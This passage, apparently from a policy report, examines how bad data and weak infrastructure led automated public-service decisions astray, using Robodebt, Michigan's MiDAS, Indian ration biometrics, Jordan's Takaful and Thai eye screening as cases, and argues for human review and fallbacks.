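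Under Robodebt, the Australian government asserted unlawful debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, roughly A$4,100 each, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Human review often worked in individual cases. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to numerous tribunal decisions that struck down income averaging, but each decision cancelled one person's debt and left the method in use. Whiteford also warned about averaging in 2017, as he recalled in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the financial regulator APRA, the scheme had been under heavy public criticism since the end of 2016. Only withdrawing the method could have protected people who never appealed, and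 the government did not do that until November 2019.

Catherine Holmes's Royal Commission into the scheme reported in July 2023. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* states that averaging, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. The Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission's description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Holmes heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she wrote that she had expected to learn how such an unreliable method became policy, and was startled by the many other ways the scheme failed the public. One of her 57 recommendations, listed in The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt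 scheme*, was for a body with the power to monitor automated decision-making.

A first settlement in 2021 paid victims about A$112 million. Documents that emerged during the Royal Commission then supported a new allegation that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, without a trial of that allegation. Compensation accounts for A$475 million of this, from which A$35 million goes to the company that financed the litigation. The rest covers legal and administrative costs. About 125,000 people had registered, according to *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (Garbutt-Young). Most can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment of their losses. The court expects the last assessed claims to be paid by the end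 of July 2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decide many fraud cases without any staff involvement. The software both accused people of fraud and imposed the penalties.

Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of a federal appeal ruling, explains that failing to return a questionnaire was enough for a finding of fraud, as was choosing certain multiple-choice answers. An unreturned questionnaire is missing data. The claimant may have been hiding something, but she may also have moved house, fallen ill or not understood the form. Midpage's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a summary of an earlier ruling in the same case, describes a penalty of four times the money at issue,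 which the agency could collect by seizing wages and tax refunds.

The agency also used a version of Australia's averaging method. Suppose a claimant earned US$5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other nine. Averaging spreads her wages over all 13 weeks, at US$400 a week, so she appears to have worked while claiming and concealed it. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

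The most often quoted error rate, 93%, comes from the agency's own check of 22,427 cases, reported in FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) attributes the state auditor's similar figure of 92% to appeals, in which only 8% of fraud findings were upheld. However, people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

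*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, gives the fullest count. Reviewers examined 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed. They reversed about 44,000 fraud findings: 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that an investigator had also handled. The agency said most of these people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to defraud anyone. It might have been fair to make them repay the benefits, but not to penalize them. The records could at best show an overpayment, since neither an unreturned form nor an average could establish intent.

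The agency also had a financial interest in these findings. According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), the fund that received fraud penalties and interest grew from just over US$3 million in 2011 to about US$155 million in 2016.

Claimants sued in 2015. The State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) reports that the Michigan Supreme Court limited the class in 2019 to people from whom the agency had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015. In 2022 the court held in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* that people can generally sue the state for damages when it violates their constitutional rights. The case then settled for US$20 million, and a court gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Claimants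 also sued agency staff personally in federal court. The appeal court first held that the claimants' right to notice and a hearing was clear, but in 2023 it ruled for the supervisors because the claimants had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law.

### Mislinked records in Telangana and poverty proxies in Jordan

In Telangana, a state in southern India, a system called Samagra Vedika combines government databases into a profile of each resident, which officials use to decide who may receive subsidised food. Bismillah Bee was refused because the system confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. The Pulitzer Center, which supported the reporting, reports that the state cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice.

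Many of those decisions may have been correct. The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead* reports that over 15,000 people were wrongly denied food, less than 1% of the total. That figure includes only known errors, so the real share could be higher. Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards* reported that India's Supreme Court told officials to verify all the cancelled cards in the field.

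In Jordan, the problem is that the data are unreliable signs of poverty. The Takaful programme, which the World Bank finances, first excludes households that don't meet basic criteria, such as falling below the official poverty line. An algorithm then ranks the rest by poverty using 57 indicators, and the programme pays the poorest because it cannot afford to pay them all. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) found that owning even an old car makes a family rank as less poor than an otherwise identical family without one, and that using more water and electricity may count against a household. Mariam, who lives in one of the country's poorest villages, suspected that her family lost its payments in 2022 because of her car. She needed it to fetch water and sometimes could not afford the diesel.

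The application form could also make the data worse. Abdelhameed, who works in a coffee shop, earned 250 dinars a month and spent about 460, and his siblings abroad sometimes covered the difference. He could apply only after lowering the expenses on the form to match his income. The agency says it accepts expenses up to about 20% above income. The algorithm also counts only Jordanian members of a household, so a Jordanian woman with a foreign husband and children appears to have a much smaller family than she does.

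Human Rights Watch interviewed 36 people or families who had applied to Takaful. These interviews show how the proxies can fail, but they are too few to show how often. The agency says no single indicator excludes a household, but concedes that owning a car less than five years old does, as does owning a business worth 3,000 dinars or more. The World Bank defends the programme as one of Jordan's most cost-effective against poverty. Both defences could be true of the programme as a whole even if Mariam's ranking was wrong. Human Rights Watch would abolish the ranking and pay benefits to everyone in a broad category, such as children or the elderly. This would remove the proxies' errors, at an estimated cost of just under 1% of national income in the first year.

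### The argument for a human decision

Cases like these are often presented as if bad data were reason enough to bring in a person. The argument needs three premises:

1. The record is defective in a way that could change the decision.
2. A person can obtain what the record lacks.
3. The person will act on what she learns.

If all three are true, and the improvement is worth its cost under the rule in the previous section, a person should decide.

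Some missing facts are easier for a person to obtain than others. In Haryana, another Indian state, thousands of people lost their pensions because a database listed them as dead, according to The Reporters' Collective. An official could correct that kind of error by meeting the pensioner. Michigan's reviewers had a harder task. They needed employers to break quarterly wages down by week, but employers often would not comply, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

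Officials may also not act on what they learn. The authorities in Telangana eventually accepted that Bismillah Bee's husband had not owned a car, then gave another reason for refusing her. She had been waiting for her rations for more than seven years.

### Miscalculated scores in Allegheny County

A computer fault in Pennsylvania created something close to an experiment on both questions. Call workers on Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. From August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about the family. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home scored 18 or more, the worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop the case. For a time, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of the data behind the score, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low.

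De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with what the workers did up to December 2017. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate and families already under investigation. The remaining 11,802 referrals, from before and after the tool's introduction, were ones in which workers had a choice.

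Workers coped well with scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases in which the correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. If the correct score was high enough that dropping the case would have required a supervisor's approval, they investigated at about the same rate no matter how low the displayed score was, even when it was more than 12 points too low. Later events supported their judgement, as social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose displayed score was 11 to 15 and too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

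Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of the cases that the tool flagged as needing approval to drop, and 57% of those it had flagged by mistake. Some of the wrongly flagged families would have faced an investigation anyway, since workers investigated about 45% of cases overall. Still, an inflated score is the error most like a false accusation of benefit fraud, and workers only partly corrected for it. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study that found the opposite pattern among Maryland judges, who tended to discount sentencing recommendations that were mistakenly too harsh and to follow ones that were mistakenly too lenient for violent offences.

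The workers seem to have used the score and departed from it when what they heard or read gave them reason to. Before the tool was introduced, they investigated 58% of the cases that it would have placed in the top category, and afterwards 71%. They therefore did not ignore the tool, although workers who ignored it and simply listened to the caller would also have made better decisions than those based on a faulty score.

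The study has other limits. It compares workers' decisions with a corrected prediction from the same model, which may itself be wrong about a child. Most of the miscalculations were small. The researchers studied past events, so they could not vary the working conditions to see which ones mattered. They suspected it mattered that workers could open the original records, which still had the correct facts, and that they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Staff hired later might rely on the score more.

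With those reservations, De-Arteaga and colleagues offer good evidence that people with a separate source of facts can often make up for a bad score. Their study provides little evidence about a clerk whose only source is the faulty database. The workers corrected individual cases but did not find the underlying fault, which kept producing wrong scores.

### People also decide badly on bad records

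One objection is that a person with the same bad record will also decide badly, as the worked example illustrated. Michigan's review supports this objection, because it overturned 44% of the fraud findings in which an investigator had been involved. The rate was about twice as high for the computer alone, but the software had chosen which cases to refer to investigators, so the difference may reflect the cases more than the investigators.

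By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872. According to the agency, the original finding in 72% of the reversals had relied on wages averaged over a quarter. Staff involvement had not stopped the agency from using this bad rule. In another 7.5%, the information that cleared the claimant had arrived after the decision and nobody had acted on it. In 15%, the agency had reached the claimant and learned new information.

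The objection is much weaker once someone makes enquiries. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or modified 41% of the Michigan agency's decisions that came before them, and the agency observed that hearings often brought out facts it hadn't had. Appeals are not a random sample, so that percentage cannot be applied to every claim. But it is consistent with the 15%, and both figures suggest that the useful part of human involvement is the conversation with the claimant, which an agency under pressure is likely to cut first.

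### When to use a person, repair the data or make no adverse decision

The best reason for a human decision is a missing or outdated fact that someone can still supply. The claimant usually knows when she stopped work or who lives in her house. An official should ask her before refusing or stopping a payment, then correct the record so that the next system does not repeat the mistake. Where the same field is missing for thousands of people, collecting the information properly once will be cheaper than telephoning everyone each year.

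When a claimant's record is wrongly linked to a car owner's, an official should check her identity documents to establish that she is not the owner. But if the false link stays in the database, another agency may refuse her next month. The agency that made the match therefore also has to remove it and look for other people whom the same matching rule has confused. Until it has done so, it should not refuse anyone based on a match alone.

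Case-by-case human decisions are a poor remedy for a bad proxy. A caseworker in Jordan could listen to Mariam explain why she needs a car, but the ranking stands unless the rules let the caseworker act on that. If they do, Mariam moves up the list and, because the budget is fixed, another family moves down. That family may be just as poor and may never have met a caseworker. Changing the indicator for everyone is better. If a model was built on a different population, the agency likewise needs new data or a new model, and it should stop using the existing one for the affected group in the meantime. People can decide those cases until then if they have better information than the model had.

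Neither a machine nor a person should make an adverse decision when the record cannot establish the fact the decision depends on and nobody can obtain it. Michigan's reviewers eventually adopted such a rule for averaged wages, reversing the fraud finding unless the employer supplied weekly figures. If Australia had done the same, it could have used an annual income figure to start an inquiry, but not to establish a debt.

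One difficulty is that dishonest claimants would have a reason to withhold their records. An agency can reasonably draw conclusions when a claimant refuses to hand over a bank statement she could download in a minute, but not when the records were held by an employer that closed years ago or when she never received the request. Telling these cases apart is a suitable job for a person, and the agency should have to show that the claimant received the request and was able to answer it.

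A rule against adverse decisions also has to cover delay. Michigan moved its fraud decisions to trained staff in August 2015, but for a claimant, a payment on hold while staff investigate is much the same as a refusal. In December 2022, after the pandemic surge in claims, the agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations, and Michigan Capitol Confidential reported that the agency had paid nothing in nearly 80% of them. Some of those claims were surely fraudulent, but the rest came from people who were entitled to the money and were still waiting for someone to look at their case.

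## Inadequate infrastructure

Even with accurate records and a good model, an automated decision depends on infrastructure, which includes electricity, a connection, working devices and sensors, identity documents, maintenance and trained staff. Chowdhury and Pick (2019), in *Digital Health in LLMICs*, a report on health technology in poorer countries, concluded that the most vulnerable people there need reliable electricity, internet access and digital literacy before they can benefit from it. Events far outside the clinic can also cause a breakdown. Hswen, Naslund and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Y*, mention a study of tuberculosis software in which fuel restrictions during unrest left the generators unable to power the X-ray machine.

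### Wrong decisions and missing decisions

When infrastructure fails, the usual result is no decision. For example, a fingerprint scanner cannot read a print, or the application page never loads. The applicant then has nothing to appeal against, as she would after a wrong refusal, and the agency may not know that she tried to apply.

Designers choose what the software does when it cannot reach a decision. If a ration shop's machine cannot confirm a customer's identity, it may release no grain, which for the customer is the same as a refusal. If an eye-screening program cannot read a photograph, it may refer the patient to a specialist. She loses a day to the journey, but she is not told that her eyes are healthy on the basis of an unreadable photograph.

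The smartphone check in Colorado's unemployment system, one of the White House's examples, in effect refused benefits to people without a smartphone. A laid-off worker without one could meet every other condition for benefits and never have her claim assessed. She would not appear in the system's error rate either, because an agency normally calculates that rate from the decisions it has made. A system can therefore have a low error rate and still exclude many of the people it is supposed to serve.

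### How small failures add up

Suppose a ration shop needs four things to work at the same moment. The power is on 97% of the time, the network is up 95% of the time, the fingerprint reader works 96% of the time and the central server 99%. (These figures are invented.) If the four fail independently of one another, the chance that all of them work is:

0.97 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.99 = 0.876

The service is available 87.6% of the time, although each part is available at least 95% of the time. About 124 of every 1,000 customers will fail on their first attempt.

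How much that matters depends on who the 124 are. If failures are random, most of these customers will succeed when they try again. But trying again won't help if all 124 live in a village that never has a signal.

| Attempts made | Customers still without grain if failures are random | Customers still without grain if one village never has a signal |
|---|---|---|
| One | 124 | 124 |
| Two | 15 | 124 |
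| Three | 2 | 124 |

An agency that looks only at first attempts will see a success rate of 87.6% in both situations. To tell them apart, it has to count the households that had no successful transaction all month.

Real failures fall somewhere between these extremes. A power cut may shut down the mobile phone mast as well as the fingerprint reader. When parts fail together like this, the multiplication overstates the total number of failures. (If every other fault fell within the network's downtime, availability would be 95%.) But the failures are also concentrated in the same places on the same days, so a customer who tries again an hour later will probably fail again. A backup can fail for the same reason, as when a village's only mast is down and residents can't use it to call a telephone helpline.

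Even when retries work, a day labourer who has to visit the shop three times may lose more in wages than the subsidy is worth.

### Fingerprint checks for food in Jharkhand

India sells subsidised grain to poor households through local ration shops. Dealers or officials divert some of it, a loss economists call leakage. To reduce leakage, the authorities began requiring customers to prove their identity through Aadhaar, a national identity number linked to a person's fingerprints, irises and photograph. The check needs a biometric reader in the shop and normally a connection to a central database.

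Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) studied this change in the eastern state of Jharkhand in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*. Sub-districts received the fingerprint requirement in a random order, so the researchers could estimate its effects by comparing sub-districts that had it with those still waiting. They treated a later reform, which reached both early and late sub-districts, as a natural experiment.

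The fingerprint requirement alone did not measurably reduce leakage. It made collecting grain slightly more costly for customers, and people who had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card lost about 10% of their benefits. Leakage fell after a later reform, in which the state used the machines' sales records to calculate how much grain each shop should still have and cut its next delivery by that amount. Dealers who had already diverted the missing grain then had less to hand out, and some of the shortfall fell on their customers. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits at some point over the whole period.

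Drèze et al., in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, call the researchers' public summaries of the experiment misleading and argue that the stock reform was too short-lived to change the diagnosis of "pain without gain". The experiment gives no support to the idea that the benefits of fingerprint checks would have outweighed their harms without the stock reform. Only part of the harm came from infrastructure. An unlinked identity number is a documentation problem, and the reduced deliveries were a deliberate policy that a perfect network would not have prevented.

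The same researchers had earlier found much better results in Andhra Pradesh. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2014) evaluated biometric "Smartcards" for paying wages and pensions there, using a random rollout over 158 sub-districts and 19 million people. Wage payments became faster and less corrupt, and access to the programme did not suffer. The rollout was incomplete, and many people went on receiving their money without a biometric check, which probably protected those whom a strict requirement would have shut out. Comparing two different programmes in two different states cannot prove this, but the researchers' later review of biometric checks in Indian welfare put safeguards first among its five policy suggestions.

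### India's rules for failed checks

On paper, India now provides for most of these failures. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) runs the Aadhaar database, and its *Circular No. 13 of 2025* (2025) contains the standard text for government notices that make Aadhaar a condition of a benefit. If a fingerprint, iris or face check fails, officials should offer a different biometric check or a one-time password, "wherever feasible and admissible". If none of these is possible, the agency may provide the benefit after scanning the secure code on the person's Aadhaar card, since an app can verify the code offline. The agency must not deny a child the benefit because of a failed check, and it must record the children it serves this way and periodically audit that record. For adults, the text refers to a separate December 2017 government memorandum on exceptions.

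Some of these steps depend on the same infrastructure as the check that has just failed. A one-time password needs a phone signal and an up-to-date number. In August 2023 the food department told Jharkhand that its central database had current mobile numbers for only 9% of the state's beneficiaries, according to a letter attached to the Department of Food & Public Distribution's *Nationwide implementation of e-KYC procedure for beneficiaries towards ensuring 100% compliance* (2024). However, the password goes to the number linked to Aadhaar, which may be more up to date. Face recognition should help people whose fingerprints have worn away, but not a shop without a connection. Himachal Pradesh was the first state to introduce it for rations, according to PTI's *Himachal becomes first state to launch Aadhaar-based face authentication for ration distribution* (2025). The offline scan is the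 best option for a shop without a connection, but the standard text permits it without requiring it, so a cautious official can still turn the customer away.

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology has told Parliament that authentication can fail because of poor network connectivity, but that no resident can be denied benefits for that reason. The food department instructs dealers not to refuse grain to a genuine beneficiary whose fingerprint authentication fails. Dealers are supposed to flag the case for a physical check, and local staff should visit people who have not come to the shop.

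In India, everyone on a ration card now has to complete e-KYC, which compares their biometrics and details with the Aadhaar database. India Development Review's *Infrastructures of exclusion* recounts that in March 2025 the central government told states to finish e-KYC by the end of April or risk losing subsidies and grain. That threat gives states a reason to drop people they cannot verify. Down To Earth's *Weathered hands, worn rights* describes a woman named Salvi who collected her ration with a one-time password until e-KYC began and that stopped working for her. Her son, a day labourer, has been supporting her.

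A failed check can also lead to a refusal months later. Under an order in force since 22 July 2025, states must temporarily disable any ration card that its holder has not used for six months, according to SCC Online's *TPDS Amendment Order 2025* (2025). If the reader rejected a household every month and the shop ignored the rules on exceptions, the household would have the same record as one that no longer wants the grain. Once a card is disabled, officials have three months to verify the household in person and complete its e-KYC (Onmanorama, 2025). The visit is a sensible safeguard, but it comes after the card has stopped working. HMRC made the same mistake when it suspended Child Benefit before asking any questions.

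Nobody can say how often this happens. The Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food & Public Distribution told Parliament that it had no data on ration cards cancelled because of e-KYC. I-CONnect's *Automating exclusion* argues that governments come to treat denied rations as mere technical failures. Publishing the number of households that tried and failed to collect grain would make that harder.

### Eye screening in Thailand

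Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if doctors do not catch the damage early. In Thailand, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, which could take up to ten weeks. Google built software that could give a result in ten minutes, with 90% accuracy in the laboratory, and tested it in 11 clinics over eight months, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*.

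Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses. The software rejected any photograph below a set quality standard because poor photographs would have made its results less accurate. Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of their photographs. They also had to upload each photograph over the clinic's internet connection. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

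By rejecting doubtful photographs, the software deferred correctly by its own criteria, but patients with rejected images then had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or paid leave. Nurses were frustrated when they thought a rejected picture showed a healthy eye. They could not simply overrule the software, and Beede and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about letting them, since most nurses felt able to recognise disease but not to judge how severe it was. Better lighting would probably have helped more patients than a better model, and so might a room dark enough for the pupils to widen, or permission to store photographs and upload them at night.

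This was an early trial, and later results were more encouraging. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports on 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The software was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. Clinics referred 31.5% of the patients for suspected disease, poor eyesight or unreadable images. To protect patients, a retina specialist also read every image, so the study cannot show how much specialist time the software would save. A commentary on the study, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, lists this as an open question, along with whether patients who get an immediate result are more likely to attend their referral.

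### Legal rights to another route

A law can require an agency to keep an alternative that does not depend on the technology, though the laws described here are narrow. India's Aadhaar Act requires that people who have not been assigned a number be offered "alternate and viable means of identification". Under UIDAI's standard text, an adult without a number can show proof that she has applied for one and a document such as a voter card or driving licence. But an official has to confirm the application on a website, so this route still needs an internet connection at some point. The guarantee also does not cover someone who has a number but whose fingerprints fail. She depends on the administrative rules, which a government can change more easily than a statute.

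American election law has a stronger model for human alternatives. Many states use software to compare the signature on a postal ballot with the one on file, but the software is less reliable for voters with disabilities, short or hyphenated names, or a new name. The White House counted at least 24 states whose laws let voters correct a rejected ballot and have it counted, and noted that some federal courts consider such a procedure constitutionally required. Officials telephone, email or write to the voter, depending on the state, so voters do not have to discover the problem themselves, as customers with a failed fingerprint or a frozen ration card often must.

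Neither law would have helped Colorado's applicants. A disabled applicant might have been able to demand another route as a "reasonable accommodation", but someone who could not afford a smartphone would have needed a different legal argument.

### Keeping a fallback usable

In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed millions of Windows computers, and many hospitals went back to pen and paper. Hospitals can do this because they prepare for it. Under a typical downtime procedure, staff keep blank order forms and recent printouts of essential records on the ward, and someone is responsible for entering the handwritten notes once the computers are back. A ration shop needs much the same preparation for when its own system fails.

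A human alternative first needs a recent printed list of the households entitled to grain and someone with time to check it. Wilton Park's *Risks when humanitarians use AI* (2024), a report of a meeting of aid specialists, warns that when a system fails, it puts more pressure on the frontline workers who have to make decisions with it. If an agency has cut its counter staff because the machines are quick, there will be long queues when the machines stop working.

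The official at the counter also needs authority to grant the benefit provisionally. The grant covers only one month, so the state loses one month's grain if the official makes a mistake. If sending away an entitled family does four times as much harm as feeding one that is not entitled, then by the reasoning used earlier for benefit claims, the official should hand over the grain whenever the chance of entitlement is above one in five. Almost anyone on the printed list whom the neighbours recognise will meet that threshold.

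The fingerprint check exists partly because some dealers steal, and a dealer who can declare a failure whenever he likes can also invent customers. A second person should therefore sign for each exception, and inspectors should visit a random sample of the households. If one shop reports failures for 40% of its customers while neighbouring shops on the same mast report 5%, an inspector should find out why. Biometric Update's *Biometric hardware failures prompt Delhi government to change rations collection rules* describes another approach, which Delhi tried in 2021. Households whose biometrics failed could nominate someone registered at the same shop to collect for them. This solves the problem of worn fingerprints but doesn't help when the shop has no connection.

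Staff also need practice. Someone hired after the machines arrived may never have filled in the paper register, and the printed list may be two years old without anyone noticing. Running the shop on paper for one morning every few months would reveal both problems while the machines still work.

Finally, someone has to enter the paper transactions into the system afterwards. If Jharkhand's stock calculation had missed grain that a dealer properly handed out on paper, the state would have assumed he still had it and cut his next delivery. Under the 2025 order, a household that had collected its grain on paper for six months could have its card frozen as unused.

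### When an imperfect service is better than none

Places with weak networks often lack qualified people too, so if a rule sends every difficult case to a person, there may be no one available to review it. Thailand had about 4.5 million diabetic patients, 200 retinal specialists and a target of screening 60% of the patients each year, according to the MIT Technology Review article quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Medical AI Was Super Accurate in a Lab*. To meet the target without help, each specialist would have had to examine photographs of about 54 patients every working day, as well as treating people.

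In such a place, how many people a service reaches can matter more than how accurate it is. Take 1,000 people with a disease that threatens their sight, again with invented figures. A specialist who detects 95% of cases but has time to see only 30% of the patients will find 285 of them. A program that can analyze 80% of the patients' photographs and detects 90% of the cases in them will find 720. The program is less accurate and cannot assess one patient in five, but it finds more than twice as many cases. It will also raise false alarms, which take up the time of the same few specialists, so its advantage lasts only as long as they can treat the people it refers.

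In *Ten reasons not to use AI for development*, Roberts (2025), a researcher on digital development, takes the stricter view that aid agencies should not experiment with AI on vulnerable people and should prefer technologies known to do no harm. He is writing mainly about generative AI such as chatbots, where his caution is easier to defend. Applying the same rule to eye screening would not account for the known harm of leaving people unscreened. But he is right that people with no other service are in a poor position to refuse an experiment. Wilton Park's participants suggested a reasonable compromise. They would compare the AI with a solution that uses no technology and run it alongside the existing system at first, so that nobody loses out if it fails.

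The argument for an imperfect service therefore holds where the realistic alternative is no service, the software passes on the cases it cannot read instead of guessing, and those patients keep whatever access to a specialist they had before. It is much weaker for food rations, because recognising a customer takes no specialist training and there is already a dealer in the shop. A household that loses its grain because a connection fails is worse off than it was before the machine arrived.

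## Social risk and harms the public does not understand

A benefits system with accurate records and a connection that never fails can still do harm that nobody would find by examining its decisions one at a time. One rule may repeat the same mistake across a population, the mistakes may fall mainly on one group, and people may stop claiming benefits they are entitled to. These are social risks, and the people they harm often do not know that a computer was involved.

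### What the average error rate leaves out

An average error rate doesn't show whether the mistakes have a common cause. Suppose an agency decides 10,000 claims a year and gets 2% of them wrong. If its caseworkers make these mistakes independently, the yearly total will nearly always be between about 170 and 230. Now suppose the agency applies one rule to every claim, and each year's new version has a 2% chance of being wrong for everybody. The expected number of errors is still 200 a year, but the agency will make none in most years and 10,000 in a bad one. Robodebt was a failure of this second kind, and it lasted for more than four years.

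When many institutions buy the same software, they can all wrongly reject the same person. If five employers each turn down 20% of good candidates by mistake, and they judge independently, the chance that all five reject a particular good candidate is about 1 in 3,000. If all five use the same tool with the same settings, the chance is 1 in 5.

The average also doesn't show who bears the errors. If 120 of the agency's 200 mistakes fell on the 400 claimants with foreign documents, the error rate would be 30% for them and 0.8% for everyone else.

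An agency's error rate can leave out people who are too afraid to claim, just as it can leave out people who cannot claim because they have no smartphone. If news of false accusations persuades 500 entitled families to stop claiming, and their cases were complicated and so more prone to error, the agency's recorded accuracy may even improve.

The cost rule can account for these harms only if *L*, the cost of one error, rises when errors cluster. A family that loses a month's benefit may be able to borrow from neighbours, but not if the same rule has cut off the whole street's benefits.

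### Three kinds of public understanding

People outside the agency can raise the alarm only if they know that an automated system took part in the decision, recognise that the result is wrong, and know how to contest it. Recent evidence suggests that many people struggle with all three.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) surveyed 3,513 people in the UK in late 2024. It found that 93% had heard of driverless cars, but only 18% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for benefits and 24% of AI that predicts whether someone will repay a loan. 59% were concerned about the use of AI in benefits, up from 44% about two years earlier, so many of those who were worried had not heard of it before the survey.

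Revealing Reality's *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment* (2025), a study for the ICO, drew on discussions with 33 recent job applicants. Most assumed that employers were using automated decisions, but none could recall an employer telling them so. They guessed from the speed of a rejection, or from identical rejection emails for different jobs. The groups were small, and the researchers had picked one for its negative views, so the study cannot show how many employers fail to tell applicants. One recruiter pointed out that candidates could read a privacy policy, though few did. Automated decisions are likely to become more common, since 70% of employers in a survey quoted in the ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) expected to use more AI and automation in recruitment over the next five years.

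Institutions sometimes do not know that their staff are using an AI tool, so they cannot tell the people affected. Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Lines*, interviewed 17 people who work on public-sector AI in the UK, several of whom said that council staff were secretly putting confidential case notes into ChatGPT. The interviews do not establish that this changed any decision.

To recognise an error, a person needs something to compare the result with. Maria, the Belfast mother who lost her Child Benefit, could recognise the error because she knew where she lived. The graduate in Revealing Reality's study who had to pump up a virtual balloon for a job application did not know what the exercise measured. Consumer Reports' *Majority of Americans are Uncomfortable with AI in Employment, Housing, Healthcare Decisions* describes tenants who lost homes because screening software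 had confused them with people who had similar names and criminal convictions, and who found out only after they were rejected. Such mistakes are hard to anticipate when people do not know what information organisations hold about them, and in an Australian survey covered by IT Brief Australia, 40% of people said they did not really know.

Some people also do not know how to contest a decision. The ICO's *Public Attitudes on Information Rights Survey 2025* (2025) found that 24% of UK adults who were comfortable online, and 44% of those with little or no digital experience, knew none of the general data rights it listed, such as having a company delete one's information. The right to have a person review an automated decision is probably even less familiar. Others have no way to contest a decision. The law firm A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports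 that the ICO made enquiries with more than 30 employers in 2026 and found that they did not consistently give candidates clear information or let them challenge decisions.

In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 65% of people said that appeal procedures would make them more comfortable with AI. Benefit recipients seem harder to reassure. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust in AI only slightly, and most remained opposed to it. The recipients may judge the value of appeals better than the survey's respondents, because an appeal helps only people who complete it.

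### Why complaints correct few errors

Suppose an agency wrongly denies benefits to 400 people and relies on them to complain. The percentages are invented.

| Step | Share who get past it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise that the decision is wrong | 60% | 240 |
| Know that they can ask for a review | 50% | 120 |
| Apply for one | 40% | 48 |
| Win | 75% | 36 |

The agency corrects 36 of its 400 errors, or 9%, even though 75% of the people who apply for a review succeed. A perfect reviewer would correct only 12 more. If everyone who knew about the review applied for one, the agency would correct 90. If the agency reviewed every refusal without waiting for an application, a reviewer with the same 75% success rate would correct 300.

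An agency that relies on complaints to judge its accuracy will also overestimate it. If the agency made 10,000 decisions in total, its true rate of wrongful denial is 4%, but counting only successful reviews gives 0.36%. If members of a disadvantaged group are half as likely to get past each of the first three steps, the agency corrects only about 1% of its errors in that group and will see almost no sign of a problem.

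Medicare Advantage plans are private health insurance policies that many older Americans choose instead of the standard public scheme. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, calculated that in 2023 patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the plans' refusals to approve treatment in advance, and that 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. Appeals therefore overturned 9.6% of all refusals, fully or partly. Many of the other refusals will have been correct, and many involved no automated decision. But because about four in five appeals succeeded, the plans probably also made mistakes in refusals that nobody appealed.

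Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed the fraud findings that nobody had appealed and reversed 70% of them. The reversed findings would all have stood if the agency had waited for complaints.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

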